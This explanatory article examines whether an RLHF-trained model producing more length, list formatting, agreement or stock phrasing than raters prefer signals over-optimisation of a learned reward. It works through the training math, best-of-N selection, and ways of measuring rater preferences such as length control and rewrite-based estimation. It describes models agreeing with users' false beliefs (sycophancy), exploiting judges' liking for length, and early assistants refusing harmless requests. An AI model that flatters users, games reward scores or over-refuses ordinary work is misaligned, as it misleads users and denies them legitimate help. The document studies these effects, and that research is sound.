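# Whether output features that exceed what raters prefer indicate over-optimisation

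## What is an overshoot, and what is it supposed to show?

Developers turn a language model into an assistant partly by having people choose between pairs of responses and training the model to produce more responses like the chosen ones. Assistants trained this way often show more of some trait than the task seems to need, such as length, agreement with the user, list formatting or repeated use of certain words. An overshoot is an amount of such a trait that exceeds both what a good answer needs and what people like best. It has been proposed as a sign that training optimised too hard for an imperfect measure of what people like.

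Suppose a question is best answered in 80 words. Raters compare answers that differ only in length and like 120 words best, perhaps because the extra 40 make the answer feel more thorough. A model trained on their choices writes 300. The trait here is word count, and the model's output level, the amount of the trait it shows on this kind of question, is 300. The warranted level is 80, the amount that makes the answer best by a standard of quality independent of what raters like. The rater peak is 120, where the rater preference curve is highest. This curve shows how raters' liking changes with the amount of the trait when everything else stays the same. The model overshoots because 300 is above both 80 and 120.

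Real comparisons are messier. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers meant to differ mainly in one trait. One sample pair answers a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The short answer names the heart, the muscles and stress in ten words. The long one covers the same benefits in 41 words, but also mentions jogging, resistance training and cortisol. A rater's preference for the short answer gives some information about the curve between 10 and 41 words, but researchers need choices at several lengths to find a peak. The preferred level of a trait also depends on the kind of prompt. For example, 300 words would be far too few for a guide to filing a tax return.

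### How human choices train a model

The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory book, traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. It has three steps:

- Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.
- A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any response a score. Developers fit the scores so that a wider gap between two responses predicts a more lopsided vote between them.
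- The language model then trains to write responses that score highly, usually under a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as.

In the last step the score stands in for the raters, and it can be wrong in ways that a rater would notice at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives an example. Suppose raters often prefer detailed answers to terse ones because the terse ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model may learn that length predicts preference. If the raters compared answers of 40 and 100 words, their choices don't determine how a 300-word answer should score, and the score may keep rising with length.

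Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The trained model still implicitly scores responses, and that score may also diverge from what raters prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that DPO's implicit score can deviate significantly from what people intended once the model has moved far enough from its starting point.

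Optimisation pressure is how strongly training, or the sampling of responses afterwards, favours high-scoring responses over what the starting model would have written. Over-optimisation is applying so much pressure that a higher score no longer means a response that raters like better. The survey describes a typical pattern in which the score keeps improving while actual quality levels off and eventually falls. Lambert separates this technical sense from the looser complaint that a model has had "too much RLHF". The inference from an overshoot concerns the technical sense, since it depends on a learned score that keeps rising after raters' liking has begun to fall.

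The raters need not be human. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examines four open collections of preference data, two with choices made by language models and two with choices made by people. Automated judges may have a different peak from people, so a peak measured on human volunteers is a doubtful standard for a model that learned from automated judges.

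### The criterion

For a given trait and kind of prompt, a model overshoots when its output level (L) exceeds both the warranted level (W) and the rater peak (P), that is, when L > max(W, P). Under the proposed test, a model that overshoots has probably been over-optimised for that trait.

Exceeding the warranted level would not, on its own, be good evidence of over-optimisation. Suppose the model in the example wrote 110 words. The question needs only 80, but raters like 110 words better than 80, so a model that followed their preferences faithfully would pad its answers. Zamaraeva and colleagues note from earlier research that longer responses do tend to win such comparisons. Any fault would lie in the raters' preferences, since the optimisation worked as intended.

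Raters' preferences, taken at face value, cannot explain 300-word answers if raters would have been happier with 120 words, because a process that tracked those preferences would not have favoured longer answers. The qualification "at face value" is needed because the preferred length that researchers measure later, with careful instructions and matched answers, may differ from that of the raters who supplied the training data, some of whom may have skimmed.

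The comparison with the warranted level is still necessary. A question about drug interactions might take 200 words to answer safely, while impatient raters prefer answers of 120 words. A model that writes 200 words exceeds the rater peak but gives the best answer available. Its developers may have deliberately trained it for accuracy, and a test based only on rater preferences would treat their success as a sign of over-optimisation.

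If raters' liking keeps rising across every amount researchers test, no amount in that range can count as an overshoot, because the researchers have found no peak. The criterion is also less useful when raters disagree, because the preference curve averages their ratings. If half of them want a sentence and the other half want a page, the average may peak at a length that suits hardly anyone.

### Excess, selection and over-optimisation

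An observer who finds that a model writes too much could draw any of three conclusions, in increasing order of strength:

- The trait is excessive: the output level is above the warranted level.
- Selection raised it: training favoured responses with more of the trait, and the model shows more of it for that reason.
- Optimisation went past the raters' peak: training on a learned score went on raising the trait after raters had stopped liking the increase.

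An observer can establish excess with only the finished model and a standard of quality. Showing that training selected for the feature requires comparing the same model before and after training, or examining the scores that training used. Showing over-optimisation requires that evidence and the rater preference curve.

The 300-word model could overshoot without having been over-optimised. It might have started out writing 400-word answers, a habit learned from the web pages it was first trained on, and training on human choices might then have cut them to 300. Its answers would still be excessive and above the rater peak, so they would meet the criterion. But that training would have shortened the answers at every stage and moved the model towards what raters like, which is the opposite of what the overshoot seemed to show.

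Some early chat assistants were visibly excessive in their refusals, though the cause is disputed. They refused harmless requests because of a single word, as when a user asked how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program. Critics blamed too much RLHF. Lambert considers it inaccurate to blame the training method. On his account, the models refused too much largely because their developers had asked for caution in the guidelines for the training data, which set the balance between safety and other aims.

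The phrase "rather than" is a more recent example. Zamaraeva and colleagues found it about seven times as often in language-technology papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019. Two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol, used it in every paper the researchers had them write. Raters and open reward models also favour the construction, so preference training could plausibly have selected for it. But in Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose successive training stages are public, the phrase was no more frequent in the final version than before preference training began. The models that use it heavily are commercial and have private training data. The researchers offer selection through preference training as a conjecture, which seems appropriate given this evidence.

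Selection can also raise a trait to an excessive level without over-optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies agreement with a user's false belief, one form of sycophancy (agreeing with or praising the user where the facts or the merits do not support it). No such agreement is warranted. The analysis assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and, in the simplest case, that it matches the raters' preferences exactly. Training still increases sycophancy if agreeing responses are over-represented among the high-scoring responses, which can happen because the raters themselves favour agreement.

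They then tested the mechanism on real reward models. For each prompt containing a mistaken belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When the researchers drew more samples and kept the top scorer, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. This is good evidence that selecting responses by score can increase sycophancy. It does not show that the resulting level exceeds what raters like, and in the idealised analysis the model becomes more sycophantic because it matches the raters' preferences accurately.

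A model can also be over-optimised when its answers are exactly the length raters prefer, if the errors in its reward model concern some other trait. The absence of an overshoot in length therefore rules out over-optimisation only for length.

### Two readings of "more than raters choose"

People who say that a model shows a trait more than raters choose it may mean either of two things. One is that a response contains a larger amount of the trait than raters like best, such as 300 words when raters most prefer 120. The criterion uses this meaning.

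The other kind of overshoot concerns frequency. When raters compare two responses that are alike except that one has more of a trait, the choice share is the percentage of comparisons in which they pick that one. A model exceeds the choice share when the trait appears in a larger percentage of its responses. In a sample of training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two responses used structured formatting such as lists, people picked it 65.5% of the time. This is only a loose estimate of a choice share, because the responses also differed in other ways. A model trained on such data would exceed that figure if it put 95% of its answers into lists.

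The gap between 95% and 65.5% is much weaker evidence of over-optimisation than an excess in amount. If raters favoured lists about two to one on every question, a model that always gave the more popular answer would use lists in all of its responses. The gap would be evidence against the model if the 65.5% were an average over questions with very different preferences, with nearly everyone wanting a list for a recipe and nearly everyone wanting prose for a letter of condolence. Using lists everywhere would then go against the raters on the letters. Only a separate comparison for each kind of question could show this.

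Ordinary training produces such gaps by itself. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, calculate what the standard training objective does when 80% of raters prefer one of two responses. With a setting at the cautious end of the usual range, and a starting model equally likely to give either response, the ideal result gives the preferred one 99.9999% of the time. They add that a trained model may almost always use the same one of two synonyms, even when raters hardly care which it uses.

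The starting model can have a similar effect. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a model that already gives one of two responses 99% of the time before it learns from any rater. The penalty for moving away from this starting model can preserve the imbalance even when raters are evenly divided. The learned score still matches what raters like in both calculations, so a frequency above the choice share can arise without over-optimisation.

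How often people choose an answer is a sound benchmark for how often another judge chooses it. Bharadwaj and colleagues use the rate at which people prefer the altered answers as the baseline for scorers judging the same pairs. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, while automated judges, which are language models prompted to compare responses, chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. Because both figures count choices between the same answers, the gap is a difference in preference between the two sets of judges.

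In a long text, the two readings are hard to tell apart for a single word or phrase. At the rates that Zamaraeva and colleagues report, a paper by GPT-6-sol contains about a dozen uses of "rather than", while 2019 papers on the same subjects average fewer than one. A rater comparing two sentences may prefer the one with the phrase every time, but a reader of the whole paper meets all of them. The researchers suspect that pairwise comparisons of single responses cannot detect the harm this repetition does. To find how often raters would like a phrase to occur, researchers would have to vary its frequency across a whole text and ask readers to judge the whole.

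## Why would an overshoot point to over-optimisation?

If a score matched raters' preferences exactly, it should stop favouring longer answers near the length raters like best, so an overshoot looks like a sign of over-optimisation. The standard mathematical account of preference training supports this inference under some conditions and undermines it under others.

### The training objective and its solution

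RLHF in its usual form looks for the model that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the starting model.

The reward is the learned score. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response has become since training began, averaged over the responses the trained model writes. It is zero if the model has not changed. A larger β increases the optimisation pressure by weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Many papers instead use β for the weight of the penalty, so their small values correspond to large values here.

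For any prompt, the model that maximises this objective gives a response y the probability

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z,

where p₀(y) is the response's probability under the starting model, r(y) is its reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another brings no gain, which requires r(y) − (1/β) × log(p(y)/p₀(y)) to be the same for every response. Solving for p(y) gives the formula.

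The trained model is therefore the starting model reweighted by reward. If one response has one more point of reward than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 7.4 at β = 2. A response with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, however high its reward.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered. DPO aims at the same solution, so the arguments below also apply to it.

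### A worked example with answer length

In this example with invented numbers, a starting model writes answers whose lengths are normally distributed, with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 60. Raters like 260 words best, but a good answer needs only 180.

Suppose first that the reward model has learned the raters' true curve, r(x) = −(x − 260)² / (2 × 60²) for an answer of x words. Reweighting the starting distribution gives another normal distribution, with mean

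(200 + 260β) / (1 + β).

This is a weighted average of the starting length and the rater peak, and higher pressure puts more weight on the peak. The mean is 240 words at β = 2 and never exceeds 260. Training on an accurate reward lengthens the answers because raters prefer longer ones, but the average length does not exceed the peak.

Now suppose the reward model has learned a straight line that adds 0.01 points for every word. It could make this mistake if it had been trained only on answers of 188 to 260 words, a range over which the true curve rises by an average of 0.01 points per word. The mean length becomes 200 + 36β, which is 272 words at β = 2. The model has passed the true curve's peak because the learned reward keeps rising with length.

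This is over-optimisation in the exact sense, because the learned score rises throughout while raters' average liking peaks and then falls. The peak comes at a β of about 1.7, when the mean length is 260 words. By β = 3.3 the mean is 320 words, and raters like the answers no better than the ones the model wrote before training. The harm is still slight at β = 2, where the mean is only 12 words past the peak and raters would much prefer the answers to the original ones.

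A model whose outputs start out too long, like the earlier one that began at 400 words, can overshoot even when the reward is accurate. For example, if the mean starts at 320 words, training on the true curve at β = 2 lowers it to 280, which is still too long because the model was optimised too little.

| β | Mean length: start at 200, accurate reward | Mean length: start at 200, straight-line reward | Mean length: start at 320, accurate reward |
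|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 220 | 218 | 300 |
| 1 | 230 | 236 | 290 |
| 2 | 240 | 272 | 280 |
| 5 | 250 | 380 | 270 |
| 10 | 255 | 560 | 265 |

At β = 2, one finished model averages 272 words and the other 280, and an observer who saw only these models could not tell that the 272-word model had the faulty, straight-line reward. The observer could tell by knowing the starting lengths, or by training again at a higher pressure, because the overshoot grows under the straight-line reward and shrinks under the accurate one.

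If a model doesn't overshoot, that is only weak evidence that its reward is sound. At β = 0.5, the accurate and straight-line rewards produce almost the same length, and at β = 1, the model with the faulty reward is still 24 words short of the peak.

An overshoot is more informative under strong pressure. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.1, which correspond to β between 10 and 100. If training reached its ideal solution at β = 10, an accurate reward would have brought even the model that began at 320 words to within about five words of the peak. A large overshoot under such pressure would be hard to attribute to the starting model. But real training may stop well short of the ideal solution, so the penalty weight alone does not show how far the model has moved.

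The mean never passes the peak in this example also because raters' liking falls equally fast on both sides of it. Suppose raters strongly dislike anything under 260 words but barely mind extra length. Training on their exact preferences would remove nearly all the short answers and leave the long ones in roughly their original proportions. Starting from the same 200-word model, the average would settle at about 292 words over a wide range of optimisation pressures. A modest overshoot is therefore poor evidence of a faulty reward when raters' liking declines slowly beyond the peak.

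### Why frequency behaves differently

Word count can rise past the length raters most prefer. A trait that a response either has or lacks, such as a list, can only become more or less frequent. The earlier example of an 80% majority showed how far accurate training can push that frequency, depending on the strength of the optimisation pressure.

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It gives each response a score and makes the chance of choosing response A over response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

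P(A chosen over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

If raters pick the response with a list 55% of the time, an exact Bradley–Terry reward scores it about 0.2 points above the one without. Suppose the starting model uses a list in half its answers. The formula multiplies the odds of a list by (55/45) raised to the power β. With the same raters and the same error-free reward, the trained model then uses lists 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20.

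A model's final frequency also depends on its starting frequency. A model that began with lists in 10% of its answers would use them 45% of the time at β = 10, which is below the choice share, and 86% at β = 20. An observer who compares a model's frequency with the choice share therefore learns little about the quality of its reward without also knowing the starting frequency and the pressure.

Xiao and colleagues, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse, in which the trained model virtually disregards what the minority prefers. They note that without any penalty, a 51% to 49% split among raters is enough to make the optimal model give the majority's answer every time. With a penalty weight of 0.1 (β = 10), a response that more than 70% of raters prefer appears over 99% of the time.

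They also found that starting models are often as lopsided as the one in the earlier 99% example. They had Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, generate random pairs of responses, then compared how likely the model was to write each one. The relative probability was usually close to 0 or 1, while a reward model's preferences between the same responses were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces, so it shrinks roughly exponentially as the response gets longer.

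Xiao and colleagues also tried a modified penalty, designed to make the model's frequencies match the reward model's preferences. In one comparison on Llama-2-7B, their measure of mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57, but the average answer length more than doubled, from 108 to 254. This may be because the new penalty favours improbable responses, and long responses tend to be improbable. Whatever the cause, changing the form of the penalty greatly increased length while raters' preferences and the reward model stayed the same.

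Slocum and colleagues found collapse in ordinary writing when they asked a model trained with DPO for short stories about a doctor and a close family member. The model often gave the doctor the same name, and both of the samples they print feature a Dr. Amelia. Nothing suggests that raters particularly like the name. Some concentration can still be useful. Raters in the dataset they used disagreed 37% of the time, which may reflect carelessness as well as taste, and favouring the majority's answer helps filter out random mistakes.

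Both groups blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. The reweighting formula fits this second account better where high pressure is the cause, since collapse becomes complete when the penalty disappears. The penalty is responsible in a narrower sense, because it preserves the raters' proportions only at β = 1 and with an even-handed starting model, and developers rarely train under those conditions.

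### Which traits does training raise?

The length and list examples assume that the reward depends directly on the trait. Training also moves traits that nobody meant to reward. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact expression for the change in any measurable trait g:

average of g after training − average of g before = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z.

The covariance is calculated over the starting model's responses. If responses with more of the trait tend to receive larger weights, the covariance is positive and training increases the trait. This can happen even if raters don't care about the trait. For example, if answers with worked examples score well and also tend to be long, training on those scores will lengthen answers even if length itself doesn't raise the score.

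Under weak pressure, the trait changes by about β × Cov(g, r). In the straight-line example, the covariance between length and reward is 0.01 × 60², or 36, so each unit of β adds 36 words. At any β, the rate at which the trait changes equals its covariance with reward among the responses the model produces at that β. With the accurate reward, this rate falls from 60 words per unit of β at the start to about 7 at β = 2, as answers gather near the peak and length stops predicting reward. With the straight-line reward, it stays at 36.

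For a trait that a response either has or lacks, the change in frequency is

q × (1 − q) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where q is the starting frequency and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights, exp(β × r), of responses with and without the trait. The product q × (1 − q) is greatest when the trait appears half the time and close to zero when it is very rare or nearly universal. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident enough in its knowledge to almost never endorse a user's false belief gives training little to amplify.

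Exponential weights give rare, very high scores a large influence, so the direction of the change can reverse as pressure rises. In an invented example, a starting model agrees with a user's mistake half the time. Every agreeing response scores 1. Of the responses that correct the mistake, 95% score 0 and 5% are excellent and score 3. Agreement has the higher average score, and at β = 1 sycophancy increases, with the model agreeing 58% of the time. At β = 2 the excellent corrections dominate and agreement falls to 26%, well below the starting 50%.

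The theorem has a counterpart for best-of-N sampling, a way of applying pressure without training. The developer draws N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. The change in a trait is then

N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than the response in question. With N = 16, a response at the 95th percentile of reward becomes about seven times as likely, while a middling response becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only the ranking matters here, so an extraordinary score earns no more weight than any other top score.

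Best-of-N can produce an overshoot with only a few samples. If the reward is the straight line from the length example, best-of-N always picks the longest response. The chosen response averages 234 words when N = 2, 262 when N = 4 and 306 when N = 16, so four samples are enough to push the average past 260 words, the length raters prefer most.

### When do raters' choices tilt the reward?

The covariance theorem takes the reward as given, accurate or not. Shapira and colleagues then ask when raters' choices will produce a reward that favours agreement with false beliefs. They consider pairs of responses in which one agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. For each pair they calculate the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing response, and then average over pairs.

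If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters perfectly and the reward model has unlimited data, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting responses. Weak optimisation then raises sycophancy if the average is positive and lowers it if negative.

Raters can choose agreement more than half the time even when its average log-odds of winning are negative. Suppose that, against equally good corrections, 90% of agreeing responses win 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of all pairs, but the bad responses make the average log-odds slightly negative. Very weak optimisation pressure would therefore reduce sycophancy a little. At β = 1, the model almost never produces the bad responses, and sycophancy rises from 50% to 57%. A published choice share therefore does not reliably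 predict what training will do, even if the reward model has no errors.

Real preferences may not fit a single score per response. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four responses for which the average log-odds favour agreement but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward favours correction. They also prove that the average log-odds still give the right direction when they are large enough compared with the reward model's errors. If all the choice probabilities, actual and predicted, lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by an average of 2 percentage points, average log-odds of 0.22 are large enough. Raters would produce that value if they chose agreement 55.5% of the time in every pair.

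The bias favours whatever the user believes, so a reward model can acquire it from data that covers both sides of a dispute. Raters might prefer agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. If so, training on judgements from independent raters should produce less sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues did not test this.

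### Tests on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues found the tilt towards agreement on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts in three open reward models, which had about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human choices. They took factual questions from existing tests and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting uncertainty, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure.

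The two groups of responses came from a language model instructed either to support the user or to put accuracy first. The proportion of tilted prompts was similar for all three reward models, so using a larger model did not remove the problem. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The best-of-N test used a different language model, which was not instructed to agree or to correct, and its sycophancy moved in the direction of the tilt as N grew. Some match is expected because the same reward model was used to measure the tilt and to select the winning responses. The more informative result is that a tilt measured on responses written to instructions predicted how sycophancy changed in responses another model wrote freely, even though the theory guarantees the link between mean reward and behaviour only under weak optimisation pressure.

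That language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence, because the researchers used an existing trained model and did not vary its reward.

The 30 to 40% figure may partly reflect style. A model told to support the user may write in a warmer or more assertive tone, and reward models may favour that tone whether or not the response endorses a mistake. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but did not control for length or sentiment.

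As a remedy, they propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing responses. When m₁ exceeds m₀, the penalty is (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), which is just large enough to hold sycophancy at its starting level. The resulting model is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one. A similar correction for length would keep the straight-line model at 200 words, but it would not help a model whose responses were already too long before training. The proposal has not been tested in this form, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, which is difficult when users only imply their beliefs.

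### What the theory assumes

The reweighting formula applies to a model that can represent any distribution of responses and has been trained to the exact optimum. Real models have limited capacity, and developers stop training when time or money runs out. In the straight-line example, for instance, the predicted mean at β = 10 is 560 words, six standard deviations above the starting mean. The starting model would write an answer that long about once in a billion attempts, so training could reach that length only by lengthening responses in stages.

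Limited capacity can also make a model more repetitive than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that mark each response as valid or invalid. The ideal model would produce only valid responses while keeping the starting model's variety among them. The paper makes the qualitative prediction that, if the real model cannot represent this ideal, strong pressure can drive it towards a handful of valid responses instead. The model could then repeat a word or format far more often than the formula implies, even if the reward has no fault.

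Shapira and colleagues' analysis of raters' bias assumes unlimited data, which excludes the errors that cause over-optimisation, such as extending a straight line beyond the lengths that raters compared. They accept that such errors could alter the effects they predict.

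## How can raters' liking for a trait be measured apart from quality?

The worked examples assumed a rater preference curve, but researchers have to estimate one from raters' choices between real responses, which usually differ in several ways at once. A longer answer may also be more accurate or better organised, so a vote for it does not show whether the rater chose it for its length.

### Raw win rates

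The simplest measure is the percentage of comparisons won by the response with more of the trait. This mixes raters' liking for the trait with their liking for whatever tends to accompany it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of negative responses that happen to contain more typos. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses would then measure the effect of the typos too, and more data of the same kind would not help.

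Developers can also raise or lower a model's raw win rate by changing how much it writes. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues told the baseline model to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, the rate fell to 22.9%. The judge was reacting to length or to something that came with it, and some of the extra detail may have been useful.

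### Adjusting for length by regression

Dubois and colleagues set out to estimate what the win rates would be if the two answers always had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

P(model's answer preferred) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(d/s) + instruction term).

The model term represents the model's general advantage over the baseline, and the instruction term lets that advantage vary with the difficulty of the instruction. In the middle term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of this difference, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The tanh function levels off at large values, so each further increase in length has less effect. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction when d is zero.

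Suppose, with invented numbers, that φ is 1, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the other two terms add up to 0.2. The regression then predicts that the model has a 72% chance of winning, compared with 55% without the length term.

The adjusted scores were harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed instructions. The adjusted scores also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. The comparison covered 38 models and the gain had a p-value of 0.07, so it may be due to chance.

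The higher correlation suggests that the automated judge valued length more than the public did. Chatbot Arena did not correct its votes for length at the time, so if the public had liked length as much as the judge did, removing the effect of length from the judge's scores should have lowered the correlation. The increase does not show how many words the public wanted.

In the adjusted ranking, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote relatively short answers, climbed 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The largest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

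An adjusted score is partly a prediction about answers that no model wrote, so it can be gamed. The researchers cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered set won 3.7% of comparisons, but a plain regression attributed the losses to short length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The published method includes a penalty on large values of φ, which lowered the prediction to 12.2%.

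### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena made a similar adjustment to human votes in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes adding four features to the Bradley–Terry regression that produces the site's ranking: the answer's length in tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each feature was the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, so 40 tokens against 20 counted as a much bigger gap than 520 against 500. LMSYS then normalised the features to make their coefficients comparable.

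| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the length feature is measured in standard deviations, a coefficient of 0.249 means that when two otherwise equal answers differ in length by one standard deviation, the longer one wins about 56% of the time. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent liking for lists came from the greater length of answers with lists. The coefficient for length may likewise include the effect of something unmeasured.

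Adjusting for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational, so it may not fully separate these features from quality. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, can make an answer both longer and better.

The site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and to five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena describes that analysis as observational too, because better answers may also tend to be more cheerful. Other rankings have adopted similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, for instance, describes adjusting human votes for length, formatting and loading time.

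According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for search in August 2025, after finding that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. A style coefficient estimated on one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

In May 2026 the site added two different kinds of correction. It had begun turning some ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. Voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. An answer's side of the screen has nothing to do with its quality, so correcting for it removes only bias, whereas correcting for length may also remove some of the quality.

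### When extra words carry extra content

Suppose raters care only about how many useful points an answer makes, and each point takes 30 words. One model usually makes five points and its rival three, so the first model's answers are about 60 words longer and win most comparisons. An analyst who measures length but not the number of points will find that longer answers win, and a regression on length will predict a near tie between the models at equal length. The analyst would wrongly conclude that raters like length for its own sake and that the first model is no better than its rival.

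Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step on the causal path from the choice of model to the judge's decision. Their method estimates the part of a model's advantage that does not pass through length. Ignoring the part that does is reasonable if the extra words are padding, but if they carry a necessary warning or a worked example, the adjustment removes part of what made the answer good. The regression cannot distinguish these cases because it contains no measure of content.

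When longer answers tend to contain more useful material, raters will seem to like length more than they do. An analyst may then overestimate the length raters like most and miss a real overshoot.

### Selecting pairs that match

Researchers can instead keep only pairs of existing responses that are alike in everything except the trait. This avoids assuming a formula for how length affects a vote. But researchers can match only on what they measure, and they may find too few pairs.

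Dubois and colleagues also tried averaging two win rates, one for comparisons in which the model's answer was longer than the baseline's and one for those in which it was shorter. This raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena only to 0.95. The method was also fragile, because a model that nearly always writes more than the baseline leaves very few comparisons in which its answer is shorter. When the researchers again shortened GPT-4's bad answers, the averaged win rate rose by 40.8 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the published regression.

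Sometimes two models produce almost no answers of similar length to match. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compared models that answer questions about images. One of DatologyAI's own models averaged about 30 tokens per answer, while Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-4B averaged 1,284. Their length distributions overlapped by only 2.2%, so the company could not compare this pair at equal length. Models suspected of overshooting often write at lengths where other models produce few answers, so researchers often have few matches for the models they most need to compare.

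### Rewriting a response twice

Researchers can make a matched pair from a single response by asking a language model to change one trait, such as sentiment, and nothing else. But the model changes other things too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos nearly every time, whatever trait they had asked it to change. A judge's preference between the original and the rewrite then also reflects the better spelling.

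Their protocol, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), cancels this error with a second rewrite. To test sentiment, the rewriter turns a positive response negative, then turns it positive again. The researchers compare the two rewrites and leave out the original. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so spelling no longer affects the comparison.

The researchers tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, a trait that should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began with "It" and scored −7.6 from a reward model. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. The second rewrite restored "It" but not the typos, and also scored −5.6. The equal scores of the two rewrites correctly indicate that the opening vowel had no effect for this review, whereas comparing the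 original with the first rewrite would suggest that it lowered the score by two points. Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other estimates moved further from zero.

The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average relies on two assumptions. Side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must be the same whether or not the response has the trait. Both are plausible when the side effect is a change in typos. The first is doubtful when the trait is length, because a rewriter will probably drop details when shortening and add them when lengthening. A second rewrite does not cancel that difference in content.

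The extra content counts as an error only if it isn't part of what the researchers mean by the trait. Researchers can test whether raters like padding with an instruction to add redundant phrases, or whether they like elaboration with an instruction to elaborate. Reber and colleagues accept that changing the instruction changes the trait under study.

Removing a trait from responses that have it may also change their scores by a different amount than adding it to responses that lack it, so RATE estimates the two effects separately. The effect of removing the trait is more relevant to an overshoot, because the model's answers are already long and researchers want to know whether people would prefer them shorter.

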